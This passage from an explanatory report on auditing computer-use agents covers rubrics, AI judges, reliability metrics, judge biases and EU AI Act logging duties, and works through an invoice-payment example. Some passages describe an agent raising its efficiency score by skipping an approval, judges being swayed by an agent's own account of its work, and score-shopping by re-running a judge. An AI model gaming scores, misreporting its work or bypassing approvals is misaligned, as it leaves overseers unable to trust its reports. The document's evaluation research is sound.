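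The authorisation score should also reflect how carefully people approve requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft sponsored by the nonprofit MLCommons, proposes a standard way to describe agents at financial firms. One of its categories covers agents for which a person approves every material action. An agent belongs in this category only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject a proposal. If they approve by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The portal's register should therefore include rejections and when each request reached the finance manager.

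Recovery is harder to define. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to compare written plans for repairing harm that an agent had caused. From the explanations they derived eight criteria:

- how thoroughly the plan deals with the harm
- how well it focuses on the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone can carry it out
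- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it keeps people informed
- whether it respects the user's choices

Across 1,130 comparisons, raters tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, but they often disagreed. On the 130 comparisons that two people rated, Cohen's kappa was only 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "The agent recovered well" is therefore a poor criterion, and much harder to score than "After a rejection, the agent obtained approval before it submitted the payment again."

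### Writing and applying a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a judge is the person, script or AI model that applies it to a run. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. The firm writes the criteria and their weights before anyone looks at the run.
2. It separates criteria about the outcome from criteria about the process.
3. The judge scores each criterion on its own.
4. The judge cites the steps, frames or outside records behind each score.
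5. The firm combines the scores by a rule that it chose in advance.

Writing the rubric before the run matters because people who have seen a run can fit the criteria to it. The rejected submission in step 3 of the invoice run didn't break the payment policy, because no money left the account. The firm might still want its agent to ask before submitting, and if the rubric has a criterion for this, the run loses points. A firm that wrote its rubric after the run could leave that criterion out.

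Jang and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of MyPCBench's 184 tasks. A coding agent drafted the criteria, and at least two of the researchers reviewed each task. The rubrics contain between 3 and 13 criteria, 1,191 in total. An AI judge considers one criterion at a time, with the agent's complete action history and every screenshot. It answers only "success" or "failure", and the answers are combined in a weighted sum:

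task score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is 1 if the run met the criterion and 0 if it didn't. Each w is the weight of that criterion, and the weights for a task add up to 1.

Jang and colleagues report the average of these scores alongside the "perfect" rate, which is the share of tasks where the agent met every criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81.8% but had a perfect rate of 55.4%. The smaller Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B averaged 42.5% and had a perfect rate of 7.6%, so it often made progress but rarely met every criterion. Either number alone would give a misleading picture of both models.

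The researchers also required that a judge be able to check every criterion from a screenshot. That rule suits their benchmark, where everything happens on one desktop, but it would exclude the most important criterion for invoice 4471, because the finance manager gave her approval on another computer.

### Scoring the invoice run

Suppose the manufacturer wrote the following rubric in September. The weights are invented.

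| Criterion | Dimension | Weight | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The portal accepted exactly one payment of the invoiced total to the supplier | Task completion | 0.30 | Step 5; bank's payment list | 1 |
| The payee, amount and invoice number on the form match the invoice | Process | 0.15 | Steps 1 and 2; frame before step 3 | 1 |
| The agent asked for approval before its first submission | Process | 0.10 | Steps 3 and 4 | 0 |
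| The agent's login made no unrelated payment during the run | Side effects | 0.10 | Bank's payment list | 1 |
| A signed-in person approved the payee, invoice number and total before the money left | Authorisation | 0.25 | Approval register; bank's payment list | 1 |
| After a rejection, the agent obtained approval before submitting again | Recovery | 0.10 | Steps 3 to 5 | 1 |

The score is 0.90. The rubric leaves out efficiency, which is a ratio rather than a yes-or-no question. The shortest permitted route has four steps: read the invoice, obtain approval, fill in the form and submit it. The agent took five, so its efficiency is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Consistency has no score because there was only one run.

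The bank's list supports the side-effects criterion only for payments through the portal. If the firm had also included "the agent sent no email outside the firm" but kept no mail records, the judge should mark that criterion as undecidable. Nobody could show whether the agent had sent such an email, so neither a 1 for good conduct nor a 0 for a violation would be justified.

The same rubric scores the €6,100 payment of 14 October, which had no approval in the register, much too high. Suppose that run met every other criterion and the portal never rejected anything, so recovery doesn't apply. The run would score 0.65 ÷ 0.90 = 0.72. That looks like a fairly good score, but the missing approval contradicts the firm's claim about its payments in October.

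### SoftwareGym's two judges and NorthCUA's report

Jin and colleagues use GPT-5.5 as both an outcome judge and a process judge. Each judge scores a run from 0 to 1, and the run qualifies as training data only if both scores are at least 0.8. A run with scores of 1.0 and 0.7 does not qualify, although its average of 0.85 is higher than that of a run with 0.8 on both.

Under its instructions, the outcome judge must treat the agent's messages as unverified claims and rely mainly on the screenshots. The process judge must accept different routes to the same result, but mark down loops, destructive actions and repeated attempts that change nothing. A limited retry is acceptable if the agent adapts to what it has learned, so step 5 of the invoice run shouldn't lose points.

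However, these instructions leave a gap for an auditor, because both judges must treat the user's request as the only specification of the task. If the request is "pay invoice 4471", it does not include the firm's approval rule for payments over €5,000, so neither judge has a clear reason to penalise a missing approval. The firm would have to add its policy to the instructions.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes a more detailed assessment, also for selecting training data. Its evaluator is itself an agent. It can retrieve parts of the log and inspect the original desktop or browser while that is still running. To judge an exported PDF, for example, it finds the export command in the log, checks that the file exists, and opens it to compare the contents with the source. The resulting report has six parts:

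- **Task completion:** which requirements the agent fulfilled
- **Process quality:** whether its actions were suitable
- **Efficiency:** repetition, detours and unnecessary steps
- **Safety and side effects:** sensitive operations and changes nobody asked for
- **Failure diagnosis:** what went wrong, and whether the agent or its environment was at fault
- **Uncertainty:** missing information and doubtful verdicts

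The evaluator must link each judgement to its evidence. The system also records the evaluator's own operations separately, so that nobody mistakes a change made during the inspection for the agent's work. NorthCUA sets thresholds to suit each purpose. It can require high efficiency in runs that demonstrate concise work and allow more detours in runs that teach a model to correct its mistakes.

NorthCUA's report is the better model for an audit because it reports each dimension separately, cites evidence and allows for uncertainty. But it has no separate entry for authorisation. Procedures that the task explicitly requires count towards completion, so a missing approval could appear as just one unmet requirement among several.

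### Measuring efficiency

Jang and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing each task's score by the number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both averaged 45.8 steps, but Sonnet scored 3.03 percentage points per step and GPT-5.5 scored 1.45.

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, compare agents with people instead. They worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a widely used test of agents on desktop software. Their Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) has two parts:

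WES⁺ = average over all tasks of (result × human steps ÷ agent steps)

WES = WES⁺ × (1 − average steps on failed tasks ÷ maximum steps allowed)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds in twice as many steps as a person therefore gets half credit. The second formula lowers the score of an agent that takes many steps before it fails.

Agents from 2025 rank differently by WES than by success rate. Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 completed 34.5% of the tasks and UI-TARS-1.5 7B completed 26.5%, but both had a WES of 6.6%. UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed only 23.7% but had a WES of 11.0%. These success rates are out of date. Jin and colleagues measured an average success rate of 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of 244 OSWorld tasks.

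The tie at 6.6% is partly due to the agents' different step limits, which were 50 for Agent S2 and 100 for the smaller UI-TARS model. An agent that gives up after an average of 40 steps keeps 20% of its score if the limit is 50, but 60% if the limit is 100. Abhyankar and colleagues consider each agent's own limit the fairest choice, but an auditor who compares two agents should give them the same limit.

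An agent can also raise its efficiency score by skipping a safeguard. If the manufacturer's agent read the invoice, filled in the form and made the payment without approval, it would take three steps instead of the permitted four. Its ratio would be 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33, compared with 0.8 for the approved run. The firm should therefore calculate efficiency only for runs in which the agent respected authorisation.

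### Measuring repeated success

Agents can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Two measures with confusingly similar names describe this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, calculate the second from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded:

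pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose the manufacturer runs a test copy of the invoice task ten times and the agent succeeds eight times. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and in 56 of them all three succeeded, so pass^3 is 56 ÷ 120, or about 0.47. Only two runs failed, so any three include at least one success and pass@3 is 1.

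An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with two other models, running each task three times:

| Model | Average success in one run | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

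Pass@k is useful when someone can discard the failed attempts, as with drafts of a letter. Pass^k is the relevant figure for the manufacturer's agent because a firm can't discard a payment to the wrong account. Readers should check whether a headline number is pass@k or pass^k. Jin and colleagues emphasise their trained model's 57.0% on OSWorld, which is a pass@3 score. Its average score per run was 46.8%.

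*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. For each task, it calculates (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A high score therefore shows that the agent is predictable on that task, but not whether it usually succeeds.

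Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions in different runs, first by how often each type occurs and then by their order. For an audit, the order can matter more. Suppose an agent reads, fills in, submits, asks for approval and submits again in one run, but reads, fills in, submits twice and then asks for approval in another. The runs are identical on the first measure because each action occurs equally often in both. On the second, turning one five-action sequence into the other takes two edits, which gives a consistency of 1 − 2 ÷ 5 = 0.6. They found that real agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order.

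Consistency is one of four dimensions in the study, along with robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. The study applied twelve metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability rose only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more. The newest models broke rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The study used only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and one harness for each, so the trend may differ on other benchmarks or harnesses.

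### Averages and minimum thresholds

Suppose we score two agents on completion, process, efficiency and authorisation. Agent A scores 1.0 on the first three and 0.2 on authorisation, and agent B scores 0.8 on all four. The table compares several ways to combine each agent's scores.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All four scores multiplied | 0.2 | 0.41 |
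| At least 0.7 on every dimension | Fails | Passes |
| 1.0 on authorisation | Fails | Fails |

The averages are equal even though agent A largely ignored authorisation, because its excellent scores on the other dimensions offset its low score on that one. For a firm, however, speed doesn't make up for a payment that nobody approved.

Agent B may not be acceptable either. If 0.8 on authorisation means one payment in five had no approval, the agent has broken the manufacturer's policy many times. A threshold is useful only if it suits the dimension. The firm might accept 0.5 on efficiency, but a claim that a person approved every large payment requires 1.0 on authorisation.

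Several researchers have built such limits into their scores. *Beyond Task Completion* multiplies the result of a task by six yes-or-no checks, so one violation reduces a success to zero. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness, but exclude safety and treat any decline in it as breaching a hard constraint. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of its runs would score 0.99, so averaging this score with the others could easily hide the violations.

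Hsu and colleagues go further and reject a composite score. Under their proposal, a firm sets minimum results, or "floors", before the tests begin. If the agent misses a safety floor, the firm can't issue a reliability profile for it, however high its average performance. The profile also has an overall assurance level, which describes the evidence, not the agent's performance. Level 1 rests on the firm's own documents, level 2 on tests by the firm, and level 3 on tests by an independent assessor. The overall level is the lowest of the levels for the agent's autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls, so independent tests of three areas don't raise it if nobody tested the fourth.

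Thresholds also have drawbacks. An agent that scores 0.79 against a floor of 0.8 fails just like one that scores 0.1, and a small error by the judge can change the verdict for an agent near the floor. Averages are better for tracking whether a new version has improved. The firm can use both by applying the floors first and comparing averages only among agents that pass, as long as it always publishes the separate scores.

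### From one run to a claim about competence

The score of 0.90 for invoice 4471 describes what happened on 6 October. A vendor that presents it as a "competency score" for paying invoices is making a claim about runs that nobody has seen yet. Supporting that claim requires a sample of tasks and a definition of the construct, the quality the score is supposed to measure.

An agent needs to be tested on different instances of a task as well as on repeats of the same one. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten different instances of each type of task. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of instances, but handled all ten for only 40.6% of the types. If failures had occurred at random, it would have handled all ten for only about 9%. The failures must have been concentrated in certain types, and a firm would want to know which ones before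 relying on the overall figure.

The mix of tasks also affects the result. In MyPCBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect rate of 66% on tasks in a single application and 36% on tasks involving seven or more. Testing the manufacturer's agent only on small invoices from familiar suppliers would be weak evidence about its handling of invoice 4471. Hsu and colleagues recommend combining routine work with cases near the limit of the agent's authority, conflicting instructions, failed tools, slow responses from people and hidden instructions in documents. For this firm, the sample should include duplicate invoices, a changed bank account and a case where the finance manager says no.

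Flaws in a benchmark can also affect an agent's score. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state the success criteria more clearly, GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, so part of its original shortfall came from unclear instructions. Rabanser and colleagues restricted one of their benchmarks to 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. Accuracy improved significantly after those tasks were removed, though the agents hadn't changed.

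The manufacturer could define its construct as the ability to pay supplier invoices through this portal, under version 2 of the payment policy, without an unapproved payment over €5,000. Any result would apply to the whole system the firm tested: the model, harness, tools and login permissions. Hsu and colleagues therefore give each profile an expiry date and a list of changes that void it or require new tests. If the firm replaced the model in November, it couldn't rely on October's test results without checking whether the new model behaves the same.

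## When a score can count as evidence

The bank's payment list records what happened on 6 October, while the score of 0.90 for invoice 4471 is a judge's opinion based on that list and other records. Auditors often rely on opinions, but they want to know how somebody reached them and whether another person with the same material would agree. A score is checkable if an outsider can obtain the records, the rubric and the judge's settings, repeat the judgement and compare the results.

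### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues took 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and checked whether the agents had really failed. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, independently read every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the AI judges had disagreed about the verdict or the cause. Neither group saw the AI judges' answers or the other group's. The study used the human labels for those 104 runs, with a majority vote where the groups disagreed, and the AI judges' shared answer for the other 46.

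| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In an evaluator error, the agent completes the task but the benchmark's checker rejects the result. For example, one WebArena agent correctly listed the posts that recommended a single book and was still marked as failing. These errors made up 10.7% of the verdicts. Another 4.7% came from broken tasks, which no agent could have completed. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

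The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. The rates for individual benchmarks are much less certain because each is based on so few runs.

In 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Software could flag this pattern with little computation, but Dong and colleagues haven't tested how reliably it would do so.

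They trace unreliable scores to four stages and propose rules for each:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task construction | The task is impossible, or a website has changed | Replay a sample of tasks before release; version the task, its environment and its checker together |
| Observation | The stored run lacks the decisive evidence | Keep screenshots, tool output and timestamps |
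| Scoring | The checker rejects a valid solution or accepts a shortcut | Check exactly what the task states; test the checker on valid alternatives and against human labels |
| Reporting | One success rate hides the reasons for failure | For each failure, state whether the task, the evidence, the evaluator or the agent was at fault |

The observation stage affected the audit's results. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 then found 8 evaluator errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. The researchers didn't keep the exact version of the Claude model, so nobody can repeat its half of the labelling exactly.

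The audit covered only failures, so it did not check for runs that a benchmark wrongly passed. Wrong passes matter more to an auditor, because a firm is more likely to advertise its passes. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that most safety benchmarks score only the final output or end state, although many violations happen mid-run. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 30 runs that people had labelled as successes for an earlier dataset, and judged 8 of them to be failures under their own guidelines.

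### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts. The simplest measure is the share of runs on which the two agree, but this can mislead when violations are rare.

Suppose a person and an AI judge each score 100 payment runs for authorisation, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They agree on 92 runs, made up of 86 passes and 6 failures. If both had handed out their verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 82% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

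kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

If the judge and the person had each passed 50 runs and failed 50, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. A judge that passed every run would miss all ten unapproved payments but still agree with the person on 90 of the original 100 runs, and its kappa would be 0.

In the audit of failed runs, the two AI judges agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. They agreed less on the causes of failure, with a kappa of only 0.41, so an auditor should trust a judge's verdict more than its explanation.

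An auditor needs both the share of bad runs that the judge passes and the share of good runs that it fails, because kappa doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake.

### How AI judges compare with people

Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier and compared it with two older judges. In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from 140 runs labelled by the researchers' own experts, and the second comes from 106 runs labelled by outside annotators.

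| Judge and model | Kappa | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The second figures are the fairer test, because the researchers developed their judge on the 140 runs. Even these may overstate its agreement with people, since the outside annotators used the judge's own list of criteria. The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappa 0.53 to 0.57). It seldom passed a bad run but failed almost a third of the good ones, which is reasonable for a payment agent if somebody reviews the runs it fails.

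Switching WebVoyager's judge to a newer model, GPT-5.2, wasn't enough to produce this result. On the 140-run set, the switch cut the share of bad runs the judge passed from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of good runs it failed from 24% to 44%.

Other studies report different levels of agreement. On 100 phone-agent runs in *iPrefBench* (2026), an AI judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.89 for single criteria and 0.94 for whole tasks. Only one person labelled each run, so the study didn't measure how often people disagree. On 128 runs in *iOSWorld* (2026), the AI judge's kappa was at least 0.64 with each of four annotators, and larger judges did no better. People also sometimes disagree about whether a run succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time on 931 runs.

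Because of these differences, a firm can't rely on another study's figure and has to compare its judge with people on its own kind of task.

For some criteria, the firm doesn't need an AI judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares an AI judge with scripts that read an application's exact state after the run. On 120 tasks, the scripts matched the human verdict 113 times, and the AI judge matched it 95 times. Some failed runs look nearly right on the screen, and a script can detect the difference.

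### Known biases and what reduces them

Many AI judges are sensitive to the order in which they see the options. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed judges pairs of text summaries, then swapped their positions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent answers on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these it preferred whichever summary came second. DeepSeek V4 Flash was inconsistent on only 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the second position. A manufacturer comparing two versions of its agent should therefore show the judge each pair in both orders and count a preference only if it is the same both times.

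Order can also matter within a rubric. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the order changed which answer ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the judge with the least bias overall. Shuffling the order is an easy remedy, but it doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to human ratings.

Judges also tend to favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that software can check objectively. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to pass it if the judge had written the answer. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The tests used written answers and code rather than agent runs, but a firm whose agent uses a Claude model would still be wise to choose a judge from another company.

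Judges can also give more weight to an agent's account of its work than to the evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that warnings and rubrics reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

The Universal Verifier combines several defences:

- It writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run.
- It keeps the criteria separate, so that one early mistake doesn't cost points several times.
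- It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each.
- It scores the run once from the action history and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims.
- It can repeat the scoring and take the median or the majority verdict.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of their improvement in kappa. Repeated scoring helps with random variation, but a judge that always accepts an agent's confident claims will make the same mistake each time.

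### How many runs a score needs

Suppose the manufacturer tests its agent on 20 large invoices and finds no unapproved payment. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is about 14%, so the test can't rule out a rate of 14% at 95% confidence. For n independent runs without a violation:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

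| Runs without a violation | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By the same formula, finding no wrong verdicts among 24 WorkArena runs still allows a rate of almost 12%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Paying the same test invoice 20 times shows little about how an agent would handle other invoices. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tools that audit agents, has 660 customer-service runs from four models attempting the same 165 tasks. Its margins of error were calculated by resampling tasks instead of runs, because treating all 660 runs as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were.

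The formula also holds only if the judge catches every violation. WebJudge passed 40% of the outside annotators' bad runs. If the manufacturer's judge missed violations at that rate, 20 clean results would be compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 23% (13.9% ÷ 0.6).

Sampling is a poor way to test a claim about every payment in October. Suppose the agent made 60 payments in scope and one had no approval. An auditor who checked 20 at random would have a two-in-three chance of missing it. The auditor has the bank's complete list, so checking all 60 makes more sense.

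### How a pooled score can mislead

In one of CatchBench's tests, a tool has to find permissions that an agent doesn't need. The test contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a tool misses problems or raises false alarms. The AI judge is Llama 3.3 70B.

| Source | Flag every permission | Rule-based scanner | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
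| crewai | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| mcp | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| injecagent | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| sweagent | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |
| All sources | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

The AI judge has the best overall score, but on sweagent it does worse than a rule that flags everything. Its near-perfect score on injecagent is weak evidence of skill, because in every configuration from that source the first tool is the one the user needs and the rest are the attacker's. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest scores 1.000 without reading any tool names.

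The sources also define an unneeded permission differently. For sweagent, it is one that the agent didn't use in a single recorded run, which doesn't prove that the agent would never need it. For crewai, n8n and mcp, two AI models had to agree that the permission was unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues left those two models out of the comparison, because each would automatically have found every problem it had helped define.

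They treat only crewai and n8n as evidence of how well the methods work. Even this evidence is somewhat uncertain, because the two labelling models agreed least on these sources.

The manufacturer could mislead a buyer in the same way. If its agent paid 380 small invoices correctly but skipped approval on 10 of 20 large ones, its overall success rate would be 97.5%. Zhao advises buyers to ask for results by data source, a comparison with a trivial baseline, and the exact version tested.

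Zhao also reran CatchBench's rule-based test with fixed software versions and reproduced the output byte for byte. For the AI judges, anyone can recompute the scores from stored answers, but repeating the judgements is harder. Each answer comes from a single attempt, and the files don't record the random seed or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

### What a score record should contain

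A firm can avoid such gaps by storing a record with each score. The table shows what it would contain for invoice 4471.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run | Hash of the log, number of entries, hashes of the video segments |
| Outside records | Hashes of the bank's payment list and approval register, and when the bank supplied them |
| Rubric | Full text, version, hash and a timestamp from September |
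| Judge | Exact model version and full prompt, or the name of the person or script |
| Evidence shown | Every log entry, frame and outside record that the judge received |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, order of the criteria, number of repeats |
| Results | A score for each criterion, with the steps or frames behind it |
| Raw output | The judge's complete reply from every repeat |
| Human overrides | Old and new scores, who changed them and why, and whether that person had seen the judge's answer |
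| Uncertainty | Undecidable criteria, disagreement between repeats, and the judge's error rates on runs that people labelled |
| Signer | Name, key and time, with the hash of the previous score record |

Cited steps let a reader go straight to the evidence. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reviews of coding agents in which the summary links each criticism to the relevant place in the run. The reader still has to open the link, because models overrate their evidence and often pick the wrong step. When Zhao and colleagues asked AI judges to name the step that caused the failure in each of 126 runs, GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right between 45% and 50% of the time.

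The record of overrides should show what the reviewer knew, because an AI verdict can sway people. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the annotators read about a problem they had missed. This helped, but a tired reviewer could just as easily accept a wrong verdict. The firm should record the reviewer's own verdict before showing them the AI's.

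### Re-scoring invoice 4471

Suppose the manufacturer's insurer asks an outside auditor to check the score of 0.90. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. They verify the signature on the score record, check the log against the bank's checkpoint, and confirm that the rubric dates from September.
2. They add the weights of the five criteria that the run met: 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.90.
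3. They get the payment list and approval register directly from the bank. A script checks that the portal accepted exactly one correct payment, that the agent's login made no unrelated payment, and that a person approved the payment before the money left.
4. For the other three criteria, they give the same evidence and prompt to the same model version. If its answers change, the original verdict was unstable.
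5. They ask a person and a model from another company to score those three criteria without seeing the earlier results.

The three criteria in step 3 carry 0.65 of the total weight, so most of the score doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion. Step 4 may be impossible if the provider has retired the model, in which case the auditor can only read the stored output. In step 5, everyone should first work from the same evidence. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) does this when it compares people with AI judges, so that disagreements reflect different judgements rather than different information.

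Suppose the second model gives a 0 for the match between the form and the invoice because a narrow column cuts off the payee's name in the screenshot. The score falls to 0.75. The auditor then opens the page structure saved with the run, finds the full name and restores the point. The new score record should contain both results and the reason for the change, and the original record should stay unchanged.

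### What a seal on the score leaves open

The firm can sign its score records and put them in a hash chain with outside checkpoints. An auditor can then detect later changes to a score, but not a judge's mistake, a payment missing from the log or a rubric that ignores the firm's policy.

The firm could also score a bad run repeatedly and seal only the best result. If a judge wrongly passed a bad run 8% of the time and its errors were independent, ten attempts would have a 57% chance of producing at least one pass (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Real errors are probably correlated, since each attempt would include the same misleading screenshot, but the firm could also vary the prompt until it got a pass.

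Numbering every attempt in the chain helps only if the firm doesn't try the judge elsewhere first. It is safer for the auditor to run the judge, using a prompt and number of repeats that both sides agreed on beforehand. The firm might still submit only its best runs, so the auditor should choose which runs to check from the bank's payment list and ask for a score record for each.

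## What laws, standards and courts ask of these records

An auditor can choose runs from the bank's payment list only if the manufacturer still has the logs of those runs. A contract with its bank or insurer might require the manufacturer to keep them. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't, because its logging duties cover only high-risk systems, and paying suppliers is not one of the uses it lists as high-risk.

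### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, or if it is a product regulated under the laws in Annex I or a safety component of one. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists Annex III uses such as scoring credit applications, filtering CVs and triaging emergency calls. The article's claim that a developer's agent is probably high-risk is too broad, because the classification depends on the task. If the manufacturer also used its payment agent to rank job applicants, the duties would apply to that use.

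| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, the organisation that develops the system and markets it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

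Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, an official online text, logging must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may amount to a substantial modification of it
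- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use

Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not require any particular fields, format, hash chain or signature. It also does not require logs to follow a recognised standard, although Sharif's March draft of the Agent Audit Trail states that it does.

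A signed chain of log entries fails Article 12 if the system can't record the events relevant to risk, and a court can admit an unsigned log if a witness explains how the software produced it. A Help Net Security article therefore goes too far when it argues that a log has no evidentiary value if someone could alter it unnoticed. It also goes too far when it predicts that any signed chain with a key outside the agent's reach will satisfy the aim of Article 12. The article acknowledges that Article 12 doesn't mention tamper-proofing, and its author develops a tool of the kind it describes.

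### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It did not amend the three logging articles. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. Guides written before July may still give the old date.

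The duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. For example, a vendor that first sells a CV-screening agent in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting the logging requirements. For agents, much will depend on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

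### Two unfinished standards

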